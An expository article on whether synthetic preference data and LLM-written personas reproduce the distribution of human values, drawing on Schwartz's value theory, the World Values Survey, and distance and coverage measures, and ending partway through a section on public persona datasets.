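# Does synthetic preference data cover the real distribution of human values?

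## Value surveys and synthetic preference data

Preference data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, with a mark on the one somebody preferred. Developers of language models collect very large numbers of these pairs because a model that has only learned to continue text can continue a question in many ways, most of them useless to the person asking. Training on the pairs makes the model more likely to give the kind of response people preferred. A chatbot's tone, its refusals, and its advice about family or religion therefore depend partly on whose preferences were recorded.

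Paying people to read and compare responses is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly let language models do some or all of the work. Synthetic preference data consists of preference pairs in which a model wrote the responses, judged them, or invented the person who supposedly judged them. A persona is a text description of such an invented person, for example a retired nurse in Manila who goes to Mass every morning. A model is given the persona and told to write or answer as that person.

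It is unclear how much of people's disagreement about what matters in life remains when synthetic preference data replaces human data. A value here is a lasting, general aim that a person uses to judge actions and choices, such as security or independence. Synthetic data could misrepresent human values by omitting some kinds of people, by including everyone but in the wrong proportions, or by making the differences between groups, such as Nigerians and Swedes, smaller or larger than they are among real people. A dataset with exactly one persona for each combination of values would omit no one but would get the proportions badly wrong. Checking for these errors requires measurements of real people. Researchers have mostly taken these from the questionnaires of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and from the World Values Survey (WVS), which national teams have repeated around the world since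 1981.

### What a preference pair does in training

In the most common method a second model, the reward model, learns to give every response a score r. The scores have to fit the marks, and one formula links the two:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a larger lead means a surer win. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. (Some newer methods do without a separate reward model but keep the formula.)

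Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer response A. The best-fitting scores give A a lead of ln(70/30), about 0.85. If a model stands in for those people and chooses A 95 times out of 100, the lead grows to about 2.94. A wins either way, but the preference signal for A is much stronger, and the minority has shrunk from thirty to five. A single score per response also doesn't record who the thirty were. They could be a random scatter or most of the older religious people in the sample.

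In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating generative AI, Johnson (2026) finds a similar compression in how laboratories report their results. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, charts many people's judgements as a single "win rate". Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles, charts helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a single accuracy score.

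### Four steps at which variation can disappear

Making synthetic pairs takes up to four steps, and each can remove human variation. For example, a user with a job offer abroad might ask a chatbot what to do because their father wants them to stay.

A person or a model first decides who the imagined people are. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B to write 93,312 personas, one for every possible combination of levels on ten cultural variables such as religiosity and trust. The instructions covered every combination, but the details the model filled in itself were less varied. North America and Europe dominated the countries of residence, ages clustered between 30 and 49, and 21 percent of the personas worked in education or academia.

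A model then reads the persona's description and answers as it predicts that person would. It might exaggerate the gap between groups, for example by having the nurse in Manila side with the father every time because she attends daily Mass, though many devout Filipino nurses have worked abroad themselves. Or it might ignore the description and give its usual advice in her voice, which erases the gap. Either way, the model may also understate disagreement within a group, since it could give the same answer a thousand times when a thousand people who fit the nurse's description would disagree with each other.

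The next step is to generate the candidate responses, from which a person or model picks the preferred one. Language models are prone to mode collapse, meaning their outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many are possible. Suppose a model advises the user to stay near the father in 2 percent of its responses and otherwise suggests some version of having a kind conversation and then taking the job abroad. If the developer samples two responses independently, the chance that exactly one recommends staying is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or just under 4 percent. In the other roughly 96 percent of pairs, even a faithful persona who puts family duty first cannot express that priority by choosing between the responses.

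Finally, a person or a model marks the preferred response. If one model judges every pair, the same biases affect all of them, including biases that have little to do with values, such as a preference for long answers. Voting can also remove variation. If 30 percent of judges prefer response B and the developer keeps only the majority choice of five judges, B is labeled the preferred response in about 16 percent of cases.

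Many synthetic datasets skip the first two steps, so one model writes the responses, another marks them, and the marks don't represent any particular person's preferences. Even when a dataset includes all four steps, the later ones cannot correct problems in the earlier ones, because a judge can only choose among the responses it is given. Value surveys are most relevant to the first two steps, because a persona can answer the same questionnaire as a person. They are less relevant to the candidate responses and the marks, because survey respondents don't compare chatbot answers.

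### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguished ten types of value by the goal behind each, and assessed the scheme with 97 samples from 44 countries. In the order in which they sit around Schwartz's circle they are:

| Value | What the person is after |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
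| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
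| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

After universalism, the circle returns to self-direction. Tradition and conformity share one slice, with tradition further from the centre. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, as when a promotion brings achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing novelty tends to mean abandoning customs. The theory therefore predicts which of the ten values go together as priorities in one person, and that pattern has held in hundreds of samples from over 75 countries. Synthetic respondents could match the average for every value and still violate this pattern, if the same individuals rated stimulation and tradition as their two highest values.

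Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, has people rate abstract terms such as "social order" as guiding principles in their lives. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier to answer. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale. One security portrait begins, "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings." Women get the same text with "her". Because no portrait mentions values as a topic, the questionnaire can be used with people who have never thought about their principles in the abstract.

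Some people tick high numbers for everything. Since values matter in Schwartz's theory through their priority over one another, researchers usually subtract each person's own average, over all items, from that person's scores. With three values instead of ten, and 6 for "very much like me":

| Respondent | Security | Self-direction | Power | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
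| Ana, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Chloe, raw | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe, centred | 0 | +1 | −1 | |

On the raw scores, Ben seems to care less than Ana about everything, and Ana and Chloe seem to agree about self-direction. After centring, Ana and Ben have identical priorities, while self-direction is Chloe's top value and only Ana's middle one. But centred scores always average zero, so a person who cares intensely about everything becomes indistinguishable from one who is lukewarm about everything in the same order. Centring also hides a model's tendency to rate every portrait as "like me", which is visible only in the raw scores.

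### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of the European Values Study, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981. The European University Institute Library dates its seven completed waves to 1981–84, 1990–94, 1995–98, 1999–2004, 2005–09, 2010–14 and 2017–22. Each wave consists of national surveys that use a common questionnaire, mostly in face-to-face interviews. According to the WVS, each country needed at least 1,000 respondents up to 2012. Since 2017 the requirement has been an effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. Teams that sample in clusters must interview more people to reach that effective size, because neighbours resemble each other and add less information.

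Wave 7 is the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey (WVS). According to the European Values Study, which runs the European side of a joint programme with the WVS, the wave 7 file (version 6.0.0) has 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, and the joint file has 156,658 from 92. The wave closed in April 2024 with a final update that added India and Uzbekistan. Wave 8 began in January 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) aims to reach more than 80 countries. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, an account of the South African fieldwork, gives the end of 2028 as the expected finish. A synthetic dataset made in 2026 therefore usually has to be compared with answers that are between four and nine years old.

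Equal national samples distort population proportions in the pooled survey data. At the required minimum sample size, one respondent in India represents more than a million people, while one in Andorra represents about eighty. The pooled data represent humanity only after heavy reweighting by population.

Most comparisons with language models use a small part of the questionnaire, the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places countries on two axes. In the explanation that accompanies the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, gives the indicators and the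 strength of each one's correlation with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s:

| Answer | End of the axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Traditional | .91 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | Traditional | .88 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | .78 |
| Strong national pride | Traditional | .78 |
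| More respect for authority would be good | Traditional | .72 |
| Order and stable prices come before free speech and a say in government | Survival | .86 |
| Not very happy | Survival | .81 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | .78 |
| Has not signed a petition and would not | Survival | .77 |
| One has to be careful about trusting people | Survival | .56 |

Two of the indicators combine several answers. For the indicator about children, respondents pick up to five qualities from a list. Their score ranges from +2, if they pick independence and determination but neither faith nor obedience, to −2, if they pick faith and obedience but neither independence nor determination. For the indicator about order and free speech, respondents choose their first and second priorities from four national goals. They score 1 if neither choice is "postmaterialist" (free speech or more say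 in government), 2 if one is, and 3 if both are.

A country's position comes out of a calculation on individuals. As Greco and colleagues describe the procedure, the analyst first standardises each person's ten answers, so that a ten-point scale does not outweigh a two-point one. A principal component analysis then finds the two weighted sums of the answers that capture the most variation, and a rotation called varimax turns these two so that each indicator counts mainly towards one of them. Writing PC1 and PC2 for a person's two sums, the map coordinates are

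survival to self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

and the country's dot is the average over its respondents, with survey weights that correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. A country with averages of −0.5 on PC1 and 0.8 on PC2 would land at −0.53 and 1.28, towards survival and secular-rational values.

The two components capture 39 percent of the variation among individuals, whereas two dimensions account for over 70 percent of the variation among country averages. The map therefore summarizes countries well but individuals rather poorly, because it leaves out most of what distinguishes two respondents, even on these ten questions. Greco and colleagues had the model answer the ten questions as each of their personas, and the personas covered a far wider area of the map than countries do. They attribute this to the diversity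 expected among individuals, which is reasonable. But individual human respondents would also scatter far more widely than national averages, so almost any collection of people would look broad by this comparison.

Schwartz's circle and the Inglehart–Welzel map are not independent, since rotating one relative to the other makes them more alike. If synthetic preference data agrees with both, that is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations.

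### How much variation lies within countries

Researchers who ask whether a model "represents" Japan or Egypt usually mean the national average, so it matters how many Japanese or Egyptians are close to that average. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined this in *Whence differences in value priorities?* using three datasets: the Schwartz Value Survey among students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), the Portrait Values Questionnaire in representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and the World Values Survey in 62 countries (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that is shared within cultures but differs between them.

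If people almost everywhere rank benevolence high and power low, a synthetic dataset in which every simulated respondent reproduces that ranking will correlate well with the averages of nearly every country. The dataset would still contain no information about how the countries differ.

Researchers usually measure the split with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, computed it for 243 variables from wave 7, covering 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country explained 31 percent of the variance in questions about sexuality, 26 percent for religion, 17 percent for corruption and for migration, 13 percent for the economy and 9 percent for science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied by country. Country explained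 less than half of the variance in every question. Other research has found a roughly similar split, with about 80 percent of the variation in the work-related values in Geert Hofstede's framework lying within countries.

At an ICC of 10 percent, two people from different countries typically differ only about 5 percent more than two compatriots do. If the total variance is 1, with 0.1 between countries and 0.9 within them, the root-mean-square difference is √1.8, or 1.34, between compatriots and √2, or 1.41, between people from different countries. At 31 percent, the ICC for sexuality, people from different countries differ about 20 percent more. A synthetic dataset that gave every persona its country's exact average would reproduce all the differences between national averages but, at an ICC of 10 percent, lose nine tenths of the variance.

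The map sits at the high end of this range because three of its ten indicators, religion, abortion and homosexuality, come from the domains where countries differ most. Telling countries apart on the map is therefore the easier version of the test for a model.

Adding demographic detail would probably recover only a little of the remaining variation in values. *Endogenous Partitions* sorts World Values Survey respondents from 81 countries into groups by their answers, so as to minimise antagonism (roughly, distance in answers) within each group. Two or three such groups reduce antagonism substantially, by an order of magnitude more than dividing respondents by an existing trait such as gender. In the United States, the groups divide mostly along religious and moral lines. Variation within a country therefore has a structure, and a persona made up of age, sex and nationality may capture very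 little of it.

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) describes countries without using averages. For each country in a European survey, it reports the percentage of people who most preferred each Schwartz value and the percentage who could not be classified. Two patterns accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the values' rank orders across countries. These profiles show how common the minority preferences are, which is necessary for checking proportions, but they omit everything below a person's first choice.

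Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, in *On “Nationology”* (2021), reject the emphasis on individuals. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so a large spread among individuals is no evidence against it, and that averaging over many people cancels random noise and leaves the nation's central tendency. The arithmetic supports them on averaging. In the example with an ICC of 10 percent, the sampling error of an average over 1,200 people is about 0.03, while countries typically lie 0.32 from the overall mean, so the national differences are real. Similarly, countries explain under 10 percent of the individual variance in the questions about children's qualities, yet the index built from four of these qualities correlates at .88 with the map's traditional axis. But the argument treats the variation that averaging removes as noise. That may be right for describing nations, but a training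 set stands in for individual people, so it should include the disagreement among Egyptians.

### The surveys as a standard

Neither survey captures the values of all people, and some mismatches between synthetic and human data will come from flaws in the survey. The most obvious flaw is that people are missing. The WVS covers adults who have lived in a private household in the country for six months, which leaves out prisoners, soldiers in barracks, residents of care homes, people without a home and nearly everyone under 18. According to WVS Indonesia, the sample must cover at least 95 percent of a country's population and may exclude regions that hold less than 1 to 3 percent. Whole countries are missing too. The principal investigator has to raise the money for a national survey, and the organisers' call for wave 8 singled out Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the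 Middle East as places that need one. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that all seven waves together reach 120 societies with 94.5 percent of the world's population. No single wave comes close to that, and the choice of countries affects the results. When Palikot, Haas and Kryś added the European Values Study to their data, which brought in many more Western countries, the new ICCs correlated only .60 with the old ones.

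Language is another source of error. National teams translate the English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks, so speakers of smaller languages answer in a second language or not at all. Language can also distort comparisons between models and people. If a model answers the English questionnaire as a Thai persona, but the human respondents heard it in Thai, the wording alone could create a gap that looks like a difference in values. Survey methods also vary between countries. In wave 7, most countries used face-to-face interviews, but Australia and Japan used web and postal questionnaires, and people may be franker about abortion on paper than to an interviewer.

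Response styles, such as a habit of agreeing or of choosing the ends of the scale, can also produce false differences between countries or hide true ones if they vary by country. So can reference-group effects, which arise when people rate themselves against their neighbours. For example, a fairly traditional person in a very traditional village may report being untraditional. Fischer and Schwartz checked for both in their three datasets and ruled them out as explanations for the consensus they found. This is good evidence for their own result, but it doesn't rule out distortion in every country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has no equivalent of Schwartz's centring.

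A harder dispute concerns whether the same answer means the same thing everywhere. Write a person's answer as

answer = a + b × (underlying value) + error

Two countries' averages can be compared only if a and b are equal in both. If a is half a point higher in one country, because the translated word is warmer or because religion is a matter of public courtesy there, that country's average will be half a point higher even if the value itself is the same. Statisticians call equality of a and b scalar invariance, and international surveys often fail tests of it. Schwartz's instruments have had similar scrutiny. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) studied business professionals to identify which dimensions of the Schwartz Value Survey are both internally reliable across societies and agreed on by members of the same society.

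Defenders of the World Values Survey (WVS) point to its record. By the survey's own account, successive waves since the early 1980s have reproduced the map's two axes, with countries keeping very stable positions relative to one another. The axes also correlate with answers that weren't used to compute them. In *World Value Survey Data*, the belief that men make better political leaders correlates at .88 with the survival end, and belief in heaven at .87 with the traditional end. Meaningless answers would not produce these patterns. However, a constant bias in how one country answers would be just as stable from wave to wave, and averaging over more respondents would not remove it. The record is therefore strong evidence for the broad layout of the map, but weaker evidence for small distances between neighbouring countries. A synthetic population that puts Sweden among the traditional societies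 is wrong, but one that puts it slightly to the left of Norway may not be.

Stated values also have an uncertain relation to behaviour. *What Kinds of Value Motives*, on the sources of moral attitudes, separates personal values from prescriptive ones, and a rating of importance can mix what respondents want with what they feel they ought to want. Stated values are even less directly related to preference data. Someone who puts tradition first and someone who puts self-direction first may both prefer the clearer of two explanations of a tax form, and their values would show only on a prompt like the one about the job abroad, if at all. A synthetic dataset could therefore match the surveys exactly and still predict poorly which responses people choose, or differ considerably from the surveys and do little harm on most prompts. Determining how much a match with the surveys matters would require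 data on which actual responses people choose, from people whose values are also on record.

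## What it means to cover a distribution of values

A synthetic dataset can match the human values measured by a survey in two senses. Support coverage is the share of the human range of values that appears in the dataset, in any proportion. Density match is how closely the proportions in the dataset agree with those among people. A dataset can do well on one and badly on the other, and only poor density match is easy to repair afterwards.

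Suppose a survey sorts people by the value they rank highest, and a developer has two sets of 1,000 personas to choose from. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Top value | People | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Security | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Self-direction | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Tradition | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| Power | 2% | 0% | 20% |

The simplest measure of density match is the total variation distance. With p for the human shares and q for the synthetic ones, it is

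total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

or the fraction of personas that would have to switch type before the shares agreed. For set A the differences add up to 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.60, and for set B to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.60. Both sets are therefore 0.30 away from people. But set B contains all five types, while set A contains three of the five, which together account for 90 percent of people.

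Both errors would affect training. If only people who put power first prefer the second response to a prompt, set B gives that fringe view ten times its real share, while set A omits it.

### Reweighting and its cost

Set B can be repaired by weighting its personas. Each persona gets the weight p/q, its type's human share divided by its synthetic share: 2 for benevolence, 1.5 for security, 1 for self-direction, 0.4 for tradition and 0.1 for power. The weighted shares then equal the human shares exactly. This doesn't work for set A, which has no tradition personas, so their weight would be 0.08/0, which is undefined. The smallest distance any weighting of set A can reach is 0.10, the share of people whose type is missing.

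The repair has a price, because a result that leans on a few heavy personas is noisier. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For set B, that is 1,000² / 1,484, or about 674. An average over the 1,000 weighted personas is roughly as precise as one over 674 personas drawn in the right proportions. Discarding personas until the shares were right would leave even fewer, only 500, because the 200 benevolence personas must make up 40 percent of the total.

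*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross et al., 2026) concludes from this asymmetry that support coverage should come first, because a set that covers everything can always be re-sampled to any density. Its focus is stress-testing, where one odd user can expose a failure that a thousand typical users would not. This seems right as a rule about which error to avoid, but the claim about re-sampling is too optimistic. Re-sampling requires knowing the human shares, and weights change only how much a persona counts, not its answers, so a tradition persona that answers like a caricature will still do so at the correct weight. The loss of information also multiplies with the number of traits. If personas had ten independent traits, each spread evenly over five levels that people hold in the shares above, the loss factor of 1.484 would apply ten times and come to about 52, so a thousand personas would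 carry the information of about 19. Real traits are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but correcting a broad set in many dimensions still loses a lot of information.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tried a repair of this kind in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*. They had a language model write more than 160,000 personas from the posts of real bloggers and of Reddit and Twitter users, then had a model answer a personality questionnaire as each one. For every persona, they estimated how common its answers were among a million human respondents, divided that by how common they were among the personas, and kept the 70 percent with the highest ratios. They then sampled from these, favouring personas whose answers lay close to real people's. Both steps only choose among existing personas, so neither can add a kind of person missing from the original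 pool. The cutoff could also delete an over-represented minority when it was meant only to reduce its share. In set B, the 30 percent with the lowest ratios would be all 200 power personas and half of the tradition ones.

### Rare groups and sample size

A set of personas can also miss a group by chance. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random draw of n personas misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 2 percent group and 25 personas, that probability is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. A 95 percent chance of including at least one member requires 149 personas, and even then the set will include only about three members on average, too few to show how the group's members differ from each other.

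Small sets cannot match proportions either. With 25 unweighted personas, every share is a multiple of 4 percent, so a 2 percent group is either absent or at least doubled. Paglieri and colleagues generate 25 personas for each questionnaire. That is enough to deliberately place a persona in each corner of a small space, but far too few for a random sample to reach every corner. When they draw 25 personas from Nemotron, Nvidia's public set of 100,000, a group with 2,000 members in the full set will usually be missing. The Nemotron result therefore describes what a user gets from a small draw, and is much weaker evidence about what the full set contains.

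The human sample has the same limitation. A national survey of 1,200 people has a 30 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. Nobody can check whether synthetic data covers views too rare for the survey to find.

### What common measures overlook

Total variation treats every mismatch alike. On a question with answers from 1 to 5, moving a tenth of respondents from 4 to 5 costs as much as moving them from 1 to 5. The Wasserstein distance corrects this by counting how far the answers would have to move. For ordered answers one step apart it is

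Wasserstein = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of people and of personas whose answer is k or lower. The first move now costs 0.1 and the second 0.4. Researchers often divide by the length of the scale, here 4, so that questions with different scales can be averaged. But the measure can hide what kind of error occurred. If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 5, a synthetic set in which everyone answers 3 has a distance of 2, and so does one in which everyone answers 1. The first invents a compromise that nobody holds, while the second leaves out half the population.

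The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no order among the answers. It compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)

This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Some software reports its square root, which makes the same gap look larger. Comparing each distribution with their midpoint avoids division by zero when a type is missing, but it also means that a missing type adds only half its human share. Dropping the 2 percent who put power first therefore adds just 0.01.

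Nearest-neighbour coverage measures support directly. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, devised it for generated images, but it works for anything that can be placed as points in a space, such as people's scores on ten values. Around each real person x, draw a sphere that just reaches that person's k-th nearest real neighbour. Then

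coverage = share of real people x with at least one synthetic point inside the sphere around x

This measure ignores proportions, since one synthetic point inside the sphere is enough. It can also count a very small group as covered when it isn't. If only four respondents hold a view and k is 5, each one's sphere must extend into another group, and a synthetic persona from that group may make the four look covered.

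A coverage score means little without the number of personas, because even a perfect imitation scores below 1, and a smaller sample scores lower. Naeem and colleagues proved that two large samples of equal size from the same population score about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 at k = 5. Under their formula for unequal samples, 1,000 randomly drawn real people would cover about 97 percent of 1,000 others at k = 5, while 100 would cover about 38 percent and 25 about 12 percent.

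In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested nearest-neighbour coverage and eleven related measures on simple cases with known answers, and every measure failed many of the tests. Nearest-neighbour coverage did detect when synthetic data lost nine out of ten clusters, which is the failure that matters most here. But all twelve measures failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the matching dimensions outweighed it. A synthetic population could therefore badly misrepresent how much people value tradition and still score well if it matched them on enough other values. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a dataset is good in absolute terms. Cautious comparisons between datasets of the same size are still possible.

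For the two sets of personas, the measures come out as follows:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Types present | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| People whose type is present | 90% | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| Wasserstein, if the types were steps on a scale | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Total variation after the best reweighting | 0.10 | 0 |

Set A even scores better on Wasserstein distance, although it is the set that cannot be repaired. Measures of breadth also differ from one another. Coverage, one of the six that Paglieri and colleagues use, is the proportion of the space of possible answers that lies near at least one persona, however few people give those answers.

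### Combinations of values

Comparing one list of shares with another cannot show whether the right values occur together in the same people. Take two yes/no questions, whether tradition matters a great deal to someone and whether security does:

| Tradition | Security | People | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 25% |
| No | No | 45% | 25% |

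Half of the people and half of the synthetic personas answer yes to each of the two questions, so any distance computed question by question is zero. Support coverage is also perfect, since all four combinations of answers occur in the synthetic data. But the two answers have a correlation of 0.8 among people and zero among the personas. Half of the personas answer yes to one question and no to the other, while only a tenth of people do. Reweighting the personas to match the share of people who answer yes to each question would change nothing, because those shares already match.

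The same table can show whether synthetic data preserves differences between groups, if the first column stands for living in country X instead of country Y. Among people, security then matters to 90 percent in X and 10 percent in Y, while the synthetic data puts both at 50 percent. Making differences between groups smaller than they are among people is called flattening. Caricature is the opposite error, and would put security at 100 percent in X and 0 percent in Y (50/0/0/50 in the table). Neither error shows up in the pooled shares, so some researchers compute a separate score for how well group differences are preserved, such as Cultural Divergence Preservation.

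Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, show that scoring synthetic answers one question at a time can be badly misleading, because it doesn't test whether the answers fit together. They had 37 language models answer 68 questions about work as Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of real respondents. For comparison, they created fake respondents without a language model by drawing each answer at random, in proportion to how often real people chose it. On the distribution of answers to each question, the fake respondents scored 0.997 out of 1, higher than the 0.981 scored by real people held out from the sample. On the correlations between answers, the fake respondents scored 0.011 and the real people 0.762.

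In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a related gap using the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, in two ways: by giving the small model Phi-3 Mini a persona, and by using versions of it that others had trained on each group's Reddit posts. The trained versions came closer to the human answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then compared how answers to different questions rise and fall together from group to group in the simulated and human data. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the personas scored 0.158 and the trained versions 0.090. Because the correlations are calculated across ten group averages, they show whether groups differ in the right pattern, but not whether individual simulated respondents are coherent. Larger models may do better.

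The opposite error also occurs. According to the survey of earlier work in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers correlate too strongly across questions. A simulated philosopher who holds one view of a school of thought also holds all its others, so people with mixed views are missing.

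One remedy is to reweight whole questionnaires. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), one model predicts the share of each answer to each question, and a second model fills in complete questionnaires. The method then changes how often each questionnaire appears until the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction. Individual answers don't change, so each simulated respondent stays as coherent as the second model made them. The method still depends on the second model producing the right combinations of answers.

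Nobody can check every combination of values directly. Ten values at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey has fewer than 100,000 respondents, or fewer than two per combination on average. Researchers therefore mostly check values in pairs, which for ten values means 45 correlations.

### How far apart people are from people

Two random samples from the same population almost never match exactly. With the five types above, the total variation distance between two samples is typically about 0.03 for samples of 1,000 people, 0.10 for samples of 100, and 0.20 for samples of 25. So if a set of 100 synthetic personas is 0.10 away from a sample of 100 people, it is about as close as a second sample of 100 people would typically be. If both sets had 1,000 members, a distance of 0.10 would be a clear mismatch.

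Researchers usually find this baseline by splitting the human sample at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. No synthetic dataset can be expected to beat it, except by luck or by copying. Williams and colleagues repeated the split 1,000 times and got an average match of 0.999 between the two halves' correlation patterns. When they shuffled the group averages separately for each question, which destroys any pattern, they got −0.004. The personas' score of 0.158 is therefore better than chance but far below the human baseline.

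The baseline has to use samples of the same size as the synthetic set. In the Lithuanian study, the best language model answered as 100 people and scored 0.81 on correlations. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the real answers of the same 100 people, they got 0.923, though this is slightly inflated because the 100 were part of the sample used for comparison. The held-out people scored 0.762, lower than the model, but there were only 53 of them. A split-half baseline also accounts only for random sampling variation, since both halves share any translation error.

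### Varied wording and varied values

Preference datasets rarely include questionnaire answers, so developers often measure the variety of the text instead. They use a model to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and measure how widely the embeddings spread.

*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) uses the spread of embeddings to evaluate the diversity of 58,000 synthetic preference pairs. To make each pair, one model writes five responses to a prompt, a second model ranks them with the help of tools such as web search, and the best and worst are kept. The researchers projected embeddings from this dataset and several others onto a two-dimensional map, where Anyprefer's covered nearly all of the others' area and some additional area. They also computed a condition number for 500 examples, which is the embeddings' spread in their widest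 direction divided by their spread in the narrowest, so a lower number means a more even spread. Anyprefer's dataset scored 1,390, and VLFeedback, a large dataset of preferences about images, scored 1,561.

Neither result is evidence about values. The dataset mixes general questions, photographs, medical scans and instructions for robot arms, so embeddings can be far apart simply because their subjects differ, as with a chest X-ray and a robot picking up an aubergine. The judge is instructed to favour correctness and helpfulness, so a typical pair sets a right answer against a subtly wrong one, and people with opposite values would rank the two the same way. The condition number also doesn't measure how spread out the embeddings are, because it is a ratio and would stay the same if they were all squeezed ten times closer together. None of this is a fault in Anyprefer as a way to improve accuracy,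 which is its purpose.

Even on prompts where values matter, embeddings tend to reflect differences in style and wording more than differences in advice. A model could tell the user with the job offer abroad to take it in a hundred ways, such as a poem, a list of pros and cons or a letter, and the embeddings would spread widely even though the advice was the same. Conversely, "You should go, and your father will understand" and "You should stay, and your employer will understand" could have similar embeddings because they share most of their words, but they give opposite advice. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that in their own tests on open-ended text, embedding measures struggle to separate differences in meaning from differences in style. A more direct check would be to label each response by what it recommends and compare the label counts with what people from the same population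 would advise.

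## Public persona datasets and how they were sampled

Researchers often take their personas from an existing dataset. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a third had used an existing collection without changing it. The makers of a few datasets therefore decide who appears in a large amount of synthetic data. Three of the main datasets start from web pages, US official statistics, and hand-made lists of places and occupations, respectively. None of the three was built by sampling people according to their values.

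### Where the personas come from

Persona Hub, which Tao Ge and colleagues published in 2024, is the oldest of the three and offered a billion personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model receives a piece of text and writes a free-form description of a person to go with it. Ge and colleagues used web text, so the mix of personas depends on what is on the web. The model has little to work from for people who write little online and are seldom written about.

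NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) starts from US Census statistics. The extended edition contains a million records of imaginary American adults. A statistical model first draws each person's age, sex, marital status, education, occupation and place of residence, so that the totals agree with official figures. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B then writes the descriptions, including how the person handles money, what they cook and which sports they follow. The dataset has a realistic number of old people and more than 560 occupations. According to NVIDIA, language models tend to produce ages in a bell curve when they generate personas without demographic data.

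Census tables don't give every combination of traits, so NVIDIA had to fill the gaps with assumptions. One is that a person's occupation doesn't depend on their zip code once education, age and sex are known:

P(occupation | zip code, education, age, sex) = P(occupation | education, age, sex)

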